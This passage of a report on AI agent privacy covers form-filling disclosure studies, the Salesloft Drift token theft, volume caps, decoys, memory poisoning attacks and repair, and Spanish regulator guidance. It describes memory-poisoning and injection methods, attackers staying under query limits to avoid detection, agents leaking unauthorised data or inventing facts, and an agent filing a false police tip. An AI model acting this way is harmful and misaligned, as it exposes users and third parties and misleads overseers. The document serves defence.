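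Lahjouji and Colaco use the term compositional leakage for disclosures that emerge only when someone combines several permitted answers. Selecting data field by field doesn't catch this. A small version of the problem appeared in AirGapAgent, where an email address in the form firstname.lastname gives away a name and often suggests a gender. Shim and colleagues cite research in which agents also disclosed information without writing it down, through clicks and page visits. For example, searching a shop for a pregnancy test suggests that the user may be pregnant, even if the agent fills in no personal details.

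Limiting how many questions each outsider can ask and tracking what that person has already learned would both help. Flow labels can do some of this tracking, but only if they stay attached to the data across every step and session.

### When the agent has too little data

Experiments by Cheong and colleagues, published in November 2026, are the most serious challenge to current minimisation practice. The researchers gave agents a short summary with all but one of the facts a task needed, then sent them to a web form that asked for the missing fact. That fact was in the user's other records, which the agent could open even though she hadn't authorised them for the task. The form also had optional fields, with notes suggesting that more information would avoid delays. It contained no injection or hidden text.

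The team tested three agent frameworks with models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. In runs that completed the task, agents scored about 37% on average for unauthorised disclosure, where 100% would mean disclosing every kind of protected information. Some of the disclosed information was about relatives and travelling companions, who had no say in whether it was shared.

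Agents often searched because a fact was missing from the summary. With a complete summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed nothing unauthorised on the returns form, but with one fact missing its score was 58.1%. In the travel task, however, several models left optional fields blank when a fact was missing and filled them in when the summary was complete. The notes on the form could also increase disclosure on their own. When agents had the full records and no summary, adding the notes to the returns form raised GPT 5.4's score from 0% to 85.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 2.6% to 91.9%, so newer models evidently do not keep personal data private by default.

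Some agents invented the missing fact instead. On the job application, three of the six models made up an email address in every run. This protects the user's privacy, but the employer can't use a made-up address to contact the applicant.

Explicit instructions about which records to open and which fields to leave blank helped only a little. The share of runs that completed the task without any unauthorised disclosure rose from 10.3% to 23.3%, while overall completion fell to about 30%. Cheong and colleagues conclude that minimisation and least privilege are necessary but not sufficient. But the agent could still access the forbidden records throughout, so their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that telling an agent to avoid such records is not enough.

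The researchers propose having a separate model check the form just before the agent submits it and clear any optional field whose contents don't follow from the summary. In tests with three models, this cut the score for the user's own data from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the score for other people's data from 43.9% to 1.4%, without reducing completion. But the check never clears required fields, and it relies on the form to identify them, so a dishonest website could bypass it by marking every field as required. The researchers didn't test this. Even without this manipulation, GPT 5.4 put private details into required fields.

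Asking the user to approve the finished form is a weaker safeguard. By then the agent has read the records, and the user sees a form that looks ready to send.

It would be better to make the records unreachable and give the agent a proper way to report that something is missing, such as AirGapAgent's request to the user. The user could then supply the missing fact or decide that the shop doesn't need it. Blocking access is easy when medical letters are in a separate mailbox. It is much harder on a shop's website, where the login the agent needs to return a kettle also gives it access to the user's order history and payment details.

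## Monitoring and cutting off access: the Salesloft Drift token theft

When an agent's login gives it more access than its task needs, as with the shop account, the operator has to notice misuse and cut off access quickly. Hundreds of companies learned how hard this is in August 2025. They used Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, to talk to visitors on their websites, and many had also connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Attackers stole the access tokens for Drift's connections and used them to copy customer data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

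The attackers used stolen tokens to query Salesforce directly, without manipulating the model. Salesforce accepted the queries because the tokens were genuine. A manipulated agent would abuse the same standing access, which stays open whether or not a task needs it. The companies involved published unusually exact records of how the attackers used that access.

### From the first intrusion to the last notification

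Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the thefts for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Salesloft covers the intrusion into its own systems in its *Trust Center*, and Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, gives a victim's account.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers use Salesloft's GitHub account and download some of its code |
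| Not published | They enter Drift's cloud systems and steal customers' tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | They copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Both companies notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms the email thefts; Salesforce disconnects all Salesloft products |
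| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, until 16 September |

It is unclear whether Salesforce or Salesloft noticed first. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) credits its own security teams with detecting unusual activity, while Salesloft said in its first notice that it had detected a problem in Drift. Neither document gives the time or cause of the first alarm, so detection can only be dated to 20 August or shortly before. The last known theft from Salesforce was on 18 August, and there is no sign that the revocation interrupted a theft.

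Salesloft initially underestimated the damage, saying that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were not affected. Google then found that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection, and revoked them about eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked. Some victims had to find out for themselves. Elastic, a software company, received no notification but checked anyway and found one exposed email account.

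### What the logs established

Cloudflare reconstructed the theft of its data almost to the second.

| Time (UTC) | What the attackers did | Time left before the main export |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in and listed every type of record | 4 days 13 hours |
| Wednesday 13 August, 19:33 | Ran a broad query on support cases, which returned some data | 3 days 16 hours |
| Thursday 14 August, 11:09 | Looked up the limits on automated queries | 3 days |
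| Saturday 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the support cases | 16 hours |
| Sunday 17 August, 11:11 | Logged in from a new address | 33 seconds |

The export took 202 seconds. The attackers deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished, which removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the events from other logs. Larsen and colleagues likewise found that deleting such jobs had not affected the underlying logs. An agent's operator should also keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent's account cannot alter.

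Cloudflare could tell from the logs that the attackers had taken the text of support cases and the customers' contact details, but no attachments. It then searched the same cases for secrets and found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious use of them. The logs couldn't show what the thieves would do with the rest of the data, but Google's investigators thought they mainly wanted passwords and keys for further break-ins.

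CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account.

### What to watch for in an agent

Before the Sunday, the type of query was a much better warning sign for Cloudflare than the size of the download, because most of the earlier queries returned almost nothing. A website's chat agent has no reason to list every kind of record in the company or count all its users, so a rule describing the agent's normal queries could have raised an alert more than four days before the main export. A similar rule for the inbox assistant would raise an alert when it opens a folder it has never needed, or reads health records during a task about invoices.

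A login from a new internet address is another good signal. Salesloft published the addresses that Drift used and advised customers to treat a successful login from anywhere else as suspect. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) recommends restricting access by address. That would have blocked the logins Cloudflare recorded, though attackers who had already entered Drift's cloud systems might have found a way to send queries from there. Address restrictions don't help against manipulation, because a manipulated agent connects from its usual address. The operator then has to watch where the agent sends data, for example to a recipient the user has never written to.

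A manipulated agent also leaves evidence that a token thief does not, because its actions can be compared with a real request. This comparison is possible only if the program records which request each tool call belongs to. Navaie's *From Rights to Runtime* recommends recording the tool, the data fields, the declared purpose, the decision to allow or block the call, and the outcome. The AEPD suggests alerts for repeated failed tool calls and for access to health data or other specially protected data that the task doesn't need.

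Approval prompts often don't cover reading data, which is how the Drift attackers did their damage. On 25 August, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that its own AI agents would ask for confirmation before actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, to reduce the risk from prompt injection. Every action on the list changes something rather than only reading data.

### Slow leakage

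Some leaks involve no large download. The AEPD warns of compositional leakage, which can build up over many questions that each look harmless. Suppose a man calls a clinic's AI booking agent about his former wife. He asks which entrance she should use on Tuesday, then whether she needs to fast, then how long she should park for. A receptionist might answer any one of these for a relative who seemed to be helping. Together, the answers could reveal that she is having an operation, and roughly what kind.

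The AEPD recommends looking for connections between queries, monitoring query patterns over long periods, and giving only generic answers to questions about the agent's own rules. Besides tracking what each caller has learned, a designer could track how much the agent has revealed about each patient to all callers combined, because the man can use a different phone or account for every question. This total will raise false alarms for patients whose whole family calls, so it would be better for a high total to trigger an identity check than to block the next answer.

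### How a cap bounds the loss

A volume cap limits how many records an agent's credentials can retrieve in a given period. Let N be the number of records within reach, c the daily cap, and d the number of calendar days on which the stolen or misused access works. The loss L then satisfies

L ≤ min(N, c × d)

Cloudflare's attackers first logged in on 12 August, and the tokens worked until 20 August, a span of nine calendar days. A cap of 200 support cases a day would have limited the theft to 1,800 cases. Cloudflare hasn't published how many cases it had, but a company with 500,000 would have lost at most 0.36% of them, instead of all of them in just over three minutes.

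If reaching the cap also suspends access until a person has investigated, the loss to a thief who works quickly is at most 200, whatever the value of d.

The cap has to count records rather than requests. One of the queries that Google published asked for up to 10,000 cases at once, so a limit of 200 requests a day would have allowed two million cases. The service that holds the data also has to enforce the cap, because the attackers bypassed Drift and a counter there would have recorded nothing.

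Cloudflare believes its attackers looked up the query limits so that they could stay within them and avoid detection. Such limits usually protect a service from overload and are far higher than one agent needs. It is better to start by basing the cap on the agent's own busiest day. If the agent retrieved 150 records that day, a daily cap of 200 leaves some room. But a product failure that triples the number of support chats would shut the agent down when customers most need it. Staff therefore need to be able to raise the cap, and the agent's account should not have that permission.

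An attacker who discovers the cap can take 199 records a day without triggering it. Adding a monthly cap of 2,000 would stop that after ten days. No cap of this size protects someone with only a dozen medical letters in her mailbox. Protecting her would require a limit based on the type of data, for example one medical letter per request.

### Step limits, automatic stops and decoys

A step limit caps the number of tool calls per request. If each call can return at most 20 records, a limit of 15 calls means one request can expose at most 300. This mainly protects against loops and long searches through an archive. The stranger's email requires only a search, a read and a send, so any limit high enough to keep the assistant useful would allow it.

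Automatic stops, or circuit breakers, interrupt the agent when a preset condition occurs. The AEPD lists mass access to data, attempted mass transfers and endless loops among the triggers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a working system that blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person when a classifier detects a model trying to break out of a test environment. The block should come before the alert, because waiting for a person would give the model time to finish. A classifier will miss some attempts, as the tests of model-level defences showed, so simple counters should also be able to trigger the stop.

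The stopped agent may need a reduced mode so that its users keep some service. Navaie suggests read-only operation as one fallback. That makes sense for an agent that has been deleting things, but it would not have helped against the Drift thieves, because stealing data requires only read access.

A decoy is a fake record that no legitimate task should ever touch, so any access to it raises an alarm. If a thief copies a random share f of the records and m of them are decoys, the chance of catching at least one copy is approximately

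P = 1 − (1 − f)^m

Ten decoys would have an 89% chance of catching a thief who copies a fifth of the database, but only about a 10% chance of catching one who copies 1%. A thief looking for a particular patient would probably never open a decoy.

A fake password or access key can raise a second alarm when somebody tries to use it. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attackers tested a Cloudflare customer's token, which was invalid. If they had also tried a decoy key planted in the support cases, it might have exposed the theft days before the vendors notified Cloudflare.

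Decoys work less well in a personal mailbox. The assistant searches broadly, so it may open a fake medical letter during ordinary work and then remind the user of an appointment that doesn't exist.

### Revoking the tokens

An agent often holds a longer-lived refresh token as well as a short-lived access token, and uses it to get a new access token when the old one expires. If only the access token were revoked, a thief with the refresh token could request another. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds of token.

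Salesloft could revoke access centrally for connections that used OAuth. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are fixed secret codes, had to revoke each key themselves in the connected service. A company with no list of its agent's connections would have had to compile one during the breach.

Cloudflare disabled Drift's user account, removed Salesloft's software, and disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account. It also began replacing the secrets for such connections every week. Weekly replacement might not have stopped this attack, because the attackers went from their first login to the full export in under five days. If they still had access to Salesloft's systems, they could also have stolen the new secret.

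One reason people hesitate to cut off access is that it disrupts work. Salesforce kept all Salesloft products disconnected for ten days, although Salesloft had found no evidence of malicious activity in products other than Drift. Sales staff couldn't import customer records or log their work automatically, and Salesloft had to reconcile each customer's data afterwards. A separate switch for each agent and each connection would make it easier to act on a suspicion, because a false alarm would interrupt less work.

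### Logs are another store of personal data

To monitor an agent, the operator keeps records of what people asked and what the agent read. If those records include full text, anyone who breaks into them gets the medical letters without having to manipulate the agent. The AEPD warns about this risk, and also warns that logs let an employer profile each employee who uses the agent. Detecting slow leakage makes the conflict between monitoring and privacy worse, because it requires months of records showing who asked about whom.

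The AEPD first recommends storing almost nothing in the separate components. The language model's log would record the source and type of each request, but not the prompt or the answer. Any content the organisation needs would go into a single log for each purpose, each with its own rules. The AEPD also recommends replacing names with pseudonyms and setting expiry dates.

An entry for the inbox assistant could look like this:

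```
time        2026-12-05 09:14:22
user        u-7f31
request     r-2208, summarise today's mail
tool        send_email
data        file-5093, medical, 1 record
recipient   not in contacts
decision    blocked
```

The short entry contains enough information to raise an alarm without quoting the letter. Cloudflare's experience suggests that such entries would usually be enough for an investigation too, because investigators can still look up the original records. Planted instructions are an exception, because an attacker can change a web page after the agent has read it. The operator could therefore keep untrusted text in a separate encrypted store for a few weeks and keep the short entries for much longer.

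Pseudonyms in the log only partly protect people. A colleague who knows when someone was at her desk may recognise her from the timestamps alone. The list that links pseudonyms to names also needs stricter access controls than the log itself.

The AEPD lets each organisation decide when its logs expire, but the Drift case shows the risk of a very short period. Investigators started work on 26 August and traced the intrusion back to 22 March, 157 days earlier. Logs that expired after 90 days would have lost the first two months. Navaie proposes recording only a sample of low-risk events to save money, but a slow leak consists entirely of such events. If the operator samples the detailed entries, the counters should still include every event.

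### Which alerts can a person act on in time?

The bulk export took 202 seconds, and nobody at Cloudflare could realistically have read an alert, understood it and revoked the token in that time. Once the export had started, only an automatic stop could have helped. The alerts from Tuesday to Thursday were the ones worth sending to a person, and the first came about 21 hours before any query that returned much data. The count on Saturday evening still left 16 hours to act before the export, but many companies have nobody watching at the weekend.

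The number of alerts matters as much as timing. Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day and monitoring flags 0.5% of them. At five minutes each, the 250 alerts would take almost 21 hours to review, and one person would get through about a third in a working day. The AEPD says that a human supervisor needs the authority to overrule the system, enough information to judge the case, and enough time for each decision. It also warns against blaming the supervisor for a design failure. Navaie recommends measuring how long reviews take and how often reviewers reverse a decision. If a type of alert takes an hour to review and the harm takes three minutes, code should handle it instead of a person.

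A person is a good choice for monitoring rare actions that don't need a response within minutes. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a Philadelphia police form. It indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. No attacker was involved. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). A daily list of the outside organisations to which the agent had submitted forms would have been short enough to read, and someone who saw a police department on it could have phoned the next morning.

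## Recovery: poisoned memory and actions that cannot be undone

Revoking an agent's tokens stops further access, but it doesn't undo what an attacker has already changed. Some of the damage may be in the agent's memory, which holds information it reuses in later sessions.

Suppose the inbox assistant keeps notes about its user. It reads the stranger's email about the clinic's new address and saves the address as a fact. The user deletes the email the next day. Three weeks later she asks the assistant to send the clinic her latest letters, and it uses the address in its notes. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Unlike an ordinary injection, which has to be in the model's context when the harm happens, a malicious email that the assistant reads once can cause harm later through the saved note.

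*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a version aimed at personal data. A single crafted email plants a memory that does nothing until the user brings up a subject such as health or finances. The agent then sends the information out.

### How often poisoning works

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways for text to enter an agent's long-term memory. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to store something, follow a standing policy of saving whatever seems useful, summarise a long session, or write up a finished task as a reusable procedure. Text can gain authority when it is saved. For example, Fei and colleagues mention a project instruction file that a coding agent can edit, which the program loads as a user message in the next session.

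Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 attacks on tasks such as handling email, calendars and web pages. After each attack, they checked the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction. If it was there, they opened a new session and made a related request to see whether the agent would follow the instruction. They tested OpenClaw and a similar agent called Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

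| Agent | Attacks saved to memory | Share of saved attacks that affected a later session | Attacks that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.3% | 17.4% | About 5% |
| Hermes | 66.7% | 64.7% | About 43% |

(The last column multiplies the two published rates for each type of attack and averages the results.)

Hermes saves information more readily and loads its saved notes at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. Saving readily and loading notes automatically help an agent with long projects, but they also make it easier to poison. The best of four detectors caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work, as the clinic's false address would.

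These rates come from one model and a fixed set of attacks. In the email and web tasks, the researchers put the attack directly into the context and labeled it as untrusted, which may have made the agents more careful than they would be in real use.

A stronger attacker did far better with a single email in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026). Poisoned memory was among the four disclosures that Constantin counted that month. The paper's attacker gets one attempt and never sees how the agent reacts. The attack succeeds only if the agent stores the false memory, gives the user no sign of it, and later acts on it in a new session. On 56 test cases, it succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software with Sonnet 4.6.

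The two OpenClaw results are only loosely comparable because they used different models. Much of the gap probably comes from the attacker, because Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write the emails by having it practise on a local imitation of the victim's agent. Nasr and colleagues had found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in the twelve defences they tested.

Users are unlikely to notice when an agent's memory is poisoned. Personal agents often check the inbox on a timer while the user is away, and report only what meets a condition the user has set. Few people read their agent's notes, and some memory systems keep them in databases not designed for people to read.

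### Repairing a poisoned memory

Suppose the user discovers on 24 November that the clinic never moved. The relevant part of the assistant's memory looks like this:

```
entry  last changed  made from             content
12     12 Nov        user, entry 41        Clinic contacts: phone, records address
41     3 Nov         email from stranger   Clinic has a new records address
57     10 Nov        entry 41              To send letters, use the records address
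```

The repair then has five steps.

1. Pause the assistant and copy its memory, so that the evidence survives the clean-up.
2. Find the first tainted entry. Following the "made from" column back from the false address leads to entry 41 and the stranger's email. Anything else saved from that sender is suspect too.
3. Trace what the assistant derived from it. Start a list with entry 41, add every entry made from something on the list, and repeat until the list stops growing. Here it ends with 12, 41 and 57.
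4. Remove or restore each entry. Entries 41 and 57 can go. Entry 12 also holds the phone number that the user supplied, so the right repair is to bring back the version from before 12 November.
5. Check later actions. Any tool call made with a tainted version of these entries in the model's context may have gone wrong. The log shows that the assistant sent a medical letter to the false address on 20 November.

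The stranger's email also has to be removed from the archive, or the assistant may find it again and save the same address. *MemTX* (2026) automates much of the tracing. When someone retracts an entry, the software deactivates everything derived from it and marks each resulting action as compensated or leaked.

None of this works unless the program recorded the source of each entry when it was written, because otherwise entry 41 looks like any other note. *MemLineage* (2026) lists what such a record can contain: who wrote the entry, a digital fingerprint of the original text, the time, a trust level, the earlier entries it came from, and a signature that exposes tampering.

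Asking a poisoned agent to clean up its own memory is unreliable. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) poisoned 24 combinations of agent, model and memory software with 310 cases each, then gave each agent a general clean-up request that didn't identify the problem. The agents removed the poison 86.3% of the time, but kept all the memories they were supposed to keep only 62.5% of the time. They did both in 56.1% of cases. That combined rate ranged from 21% to 93% across the 24 combinations, and the lowest and highest rates came from the same memory product used with different agents.

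*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for memory operations, compares seven repair procedures on a memory containing 30 false entries. The score is

score = [2ER / (E + R)] × S

where E is the share of poison removed, R the share of useful memory retained, and S measures whether the poison stays away afterwards. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score 0. Deleting entries by recorded source scored 0.64, the best result, and detectors that examined the entries' content scored 0.036. Even the winner fully dealt with only four of the five kinds of poison.

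Snapshots, which are saved copies of an earlier state, are necessary for entries like number 12 that mix good and bad information. But restoring everything from a snapshot also erases good changes made since it was saved. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this on text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the whole file brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. A merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, kept later edits to other paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to settle. Similarly, rolling the assistant's memory back to 2 November would remove three weeks of genuine notes along with the false address.

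### Binding authority to origin

A record of where a memory came from is less useful if the link to the source is lost. For example, when an agent rewrites a web page in its own words, the resulting note looks like the agent's own work. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and describes two other forms, in which a trusted tool repeats the attacker's text or the attacker plants several copies so that they seem to confirm one another.

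Louck proposes that a memory entry's origin alone should determine what it may be used for. Ordinary code labels incoming text with its origin. The labels combine as in CaMeL and FIDES, but they also last into later sessions, however often the agent rephrases the text. An untrusted entry can still inform an answer, but it cannot supply the recipient of a letter or payment unless two independent trusted sources confirm the recipient or the user approves that exact action.

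In tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time against an undefended agent and 47% of the time against a defence that tracked which memory entries were derived from which others. None succeeded against Louck's system, which still allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. When Louck removed the confirmation route, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. A defence modelled on CaMeL and FIDES did no better than no defence, because the test assumed that this defence treated everything in memory as clean. This is a reason to save the labels with the memory.

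Like the zeros reported for CaMeL and FIDES, this zero follows from the rule as long as the labels are right, an assumption Louck states. For a private mailbox, the confirmation route is a bigger worry. A company can check a supplier's account against its own register and with the bank, but a patient rarely has two independent records of her clinic's address, so the decision usually falls to her. The rule also lets untrusted entries shape answers, so the assistant could tell her that the clinic has moved and then ask her to approve the new address, which she would probably do.

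### Separation, expiry and storage switched off

The AEPD recommends separating an agent's memory by purpose, case and user. A note saved while the assistant sorted newsletters would then never be loaded when it handles medical letters, and one employee's poisoned notes wouldn't affect a colleague. The regulator also wants an organisation's rules kept apart from users' notes, so that those notes cannot influence certain tools or final decisions. Separation would not stop the false clinic address, because the assistant would file it under medical matters.

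Expiry limits how long a poisoned entry can do harm. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an attacker's document gives a supplier's payment details and says they are valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the details but loses the date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. The program should store the expiry date in a separate field, so that summarizing the entry can't remove it. A new entry should also take the earliest expiry date among its sources. Otherwise the assistant could extend the life of a 30-day note by copying it into a new one on day 29. Deleting unused entries, one of the AEPD's suggestions, would not by itself remove a false address that the assistant uses every week.

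The AEPD also suggests switching off memory storage during high-risk steps so that planted instructions can't persist. It distinguishes this from prompting the model to ignore what it has stored. For the inbox assistant, a sensible default would be to save nothing while it reads mail from strangers and to change its memory only when the user asks. She would have to repeat herself more often, and she would have to tell the assistant to save the clinic's genuine change of address.

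### Which actions can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the person or program doing the repair must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. If an action doesn't meet all three requirements, the user may still be able to make up for most of the harm with another action.

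| The assistant's action | Can the user undo it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a draft | Yes, by deleting it | Nothing |
| Changes a label | Yes, from the log | Nothing |
| Deletes a message | Yes, until the mail service purges it | Nothing, if she notices in time |
| Cancels a booking | She can compensate by booking again | Perhaps a later date or a fee |
| Pays the wrong account | She can compensate if the money comes back | Delay, and possibly the whole loss |
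| Sends a medical letter to a stranger | No | The stranger has read it, or can |

Tools whose actions cannot be undone are common. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read data, they rated 115 (57%) as impossible to undo. These are draft ratings made with AI help. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148, again with AI suggestions, about half the ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the changes were towards "harder to undo".

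Even a read-only tool can leak data through a web request, so Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that treats any outgoing call as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs from earlier benchmarks. It would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a rule that requires approval only before changes. All 11 additional attacks were caught because the guard treats web visits as a possible leak. It added nine extra approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

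Compensation is less dependable than restoration. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs each tool call and, after an error, runs a matching action to offset it, such as rebooking a cancelled appointment. If the software finds no matching action, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That is wrong for personal data, because disclosing a letter has an effect that no action can offset. Compensation can also fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. For example, the clinic may already have given the appointment to someone else.

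### Delayed sending and staged changes

A developer can make some irreversible actions reversible for a while. If the assistant puts outgoing mail in an outbox for an hour, the user can still stop it. Suppose users notice half of the wrong messages within h minutes, half of the rest in the next h minutes, and so on. A delay of D minutes then lets them stop this share:

P = 1 − 2^(−D/h)

If h is 30, a ten-minute delay stops 21% of the wrong messages and an hour stops 75%. Delays are a nuisance for urgent mail, so it makes more sense to delay only attachments from the medical folder and messages to new recipients than to delay everything. The delay helps only if a person or a program checks the outbox.

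Sending a link has a similar effect. If the assistant shares a letter through a link to the user's own storage, she can withdraw the link and may be able to check with the storage service whether anyone opened it first, neither of which she can do with an attachment.

Staging applies the same idea to a whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts database transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. The system makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds the agent's outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks where the data in each change and message came from and whether the user's request and permissions cover that change or message. If the check passes, the system applies the changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

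Looking at the whole task helps because each step can seem harmless. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a chat channel. An ordinary agent broke policy in all 45 risky tasks in the test. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 before any harm, and Cordon stopped all 45. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume work correctly in all 15 checks. The researchers chose the tasks themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how Cordon would perform against an attacker who studies it and looks for a message that passes its final check. Some tasks also can't wait for a single check at the end, because the assistant must send a message partway through, for example to ask the clinic for free dates before it books one.

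Rolling back an agent can create new problems. Suppose the operator restores the assistant from a snapshot taken on Monday morning. It may send Monday's letters again, because it has no record of having sent them, or regain a permission that the user withdrew on Tuesday. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an attacker can provoke such repeats. One remedy is to keep a log of irreversible actions outside the snapshot, which the program consults after every restoration. The list of current permissions should also stay outside the snapshot.

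*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found almost no rollback or recovery in the systems it covered. Developers had made more progress on detecting problems than on undoing the consequences.

### Why recovery protects integrity better than confidentiality

Recovery can repair most damage to integrity but almost none to confidentiality. The user can keep her own record of what her calendar, files and notes should contain. If a manipulated assistant changes them, she can compare them with that record and restore the correct version. Confidentiality depends on the copies that other people hold, which she can't count or delete. Restoring her mailbox has no effect on those copies.

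Recovering integrity often has a deadline, though. If the assistant cancels a user's surgery and she finds out that afternoon, a phone call may be enough to restore the booking. Once the date has passed, correcting her calendar doesn't undo the missed surgery.

This difference suggests being strictest about actions that cannot be undone. The assistant can work freely on drafts and labels if the program keeps a history, which also spares the user many approval prompts. Medical letters need protection in advance, by limiting the assistant's access to them and the channels through which it can send data out. The AEPD lists sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data as irreversible actions that should require human approval. To avoid approval fatigue, a designer could require approval only for sensitive data and new recipients.

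After a disclosure, the operator can prevent another by cutting off access and removing the planted memory. The operator should then be able to tell from the logs exactly which letters went out, so the user doesn't have to assume they all did. If a letter contained a password or an insurance login, she can change it, much as Cloudflare replaced its exposed tokens. If a letter went by mistake to an honest recipient, she can ask that person to delete it, but a thief will ignore such a request.

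Other people named in the letters may also need to hear about the leak, and data protection law sometimes requires the organisation responsible to tell them. The warning is useful even though the diagnosis can't be made secret again, because someone who holds a medical letter can pose convincingly as the clinic that wrote it. The patient should ring the clinic on a number she already has before answering any message that quotes the letter.

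## What data protection law asks: the Spanish regulator's guide

A patient whose medical letter has leaked has legal rights against the organisation that held it. In the EU, most of these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which dates from 2016 and doesn't mention AI agents. It sets general duties, and each organisation has to work out what they require of its own systems. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, worked out much of this for AI agents in a 71-page guide released on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective*.

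The GDPR is binding law. A company that breaks its rules on design, security or breach notification risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both maximums double for breaking the basic principles or the restrictions on automated decisions. The guide is only advice, and the AEPD calls it an introductory study, so a company may protect people's data in some other way. But the AEPD also enforces the GDPR in Spain, so a company that ignores the guide should be able to give a good reason.

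The AEPD suggests starting with the questions a company would ask if a person did the agent's job. For an agent that books business trips, these are the questions it would ask about an office assistant or an outside travel agency: what the data is for, which data the job needs, and what legal basis allows its use. After that, the company should look at what the agent adds, such as memory, logs and extra online services.

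### Purpose and minimisation: Article 5

Article 5 lets an organisation collect personal data only for specified purposes, and use only the data that those purposes require. The AEPD points out that using an AI agent is not a purpose in itself. An organisation can therefore justify opening a customer's file to answer her claim, but not just to run the assistant.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sees a risk that organisations will define purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agents, the ICO tells organisations not to grant access to data just because it might be useful later. UK law has its own version of the GDPR, with the same minimisation rule.

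For each use of an agent, the AEPD wants a written policy on which services and data stores the agent may access, and controls that enforce the policy. In one example, a company wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the list, which would expose every other guest, or it could ask the organiser about that one person. In another example, a customer service agent learns from past complaints, and the company should ask whether the agent needs to remember who complained or only how staff solved the problem.

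### Design and security: Articles 25 and 32

Article 25 requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to build data protection into its systems from the start. By default, those systems must process only the data needed for each purpose. The AEPD treats choosing and configuring an agent as part of this duty, so a company that buys a finished product can't leave the design to the vendor. If the product saves everything it reads to memory, the company has to change that setting or choose another product.

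Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that suits the risk, including regular testing, but doesn't prescribe a particular technique. For agents, the AEPD recommends least privilege, credentials that expire, isolated environments for running code, and lists of permitted services. It also asks companies to study incidents at similar organisations and to introduce agents gradually, starting with low-risk work.

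The guide's weakness is that it groups dozens of measures by topic rather than by how well they withstand an attack. The AEPD asks for "strict separation between data and instructions", which no current model can reliably provide, and suggests using small language models to filter data between steps. Many defences of that kind have failed in tests where the attacker adapts to the defence. The AEPD also warns against piling up measures without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre". A company that follows this warning would put limits in ordinary code first and treat model-based filters as an extra.

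### Impact assessment: Article 35

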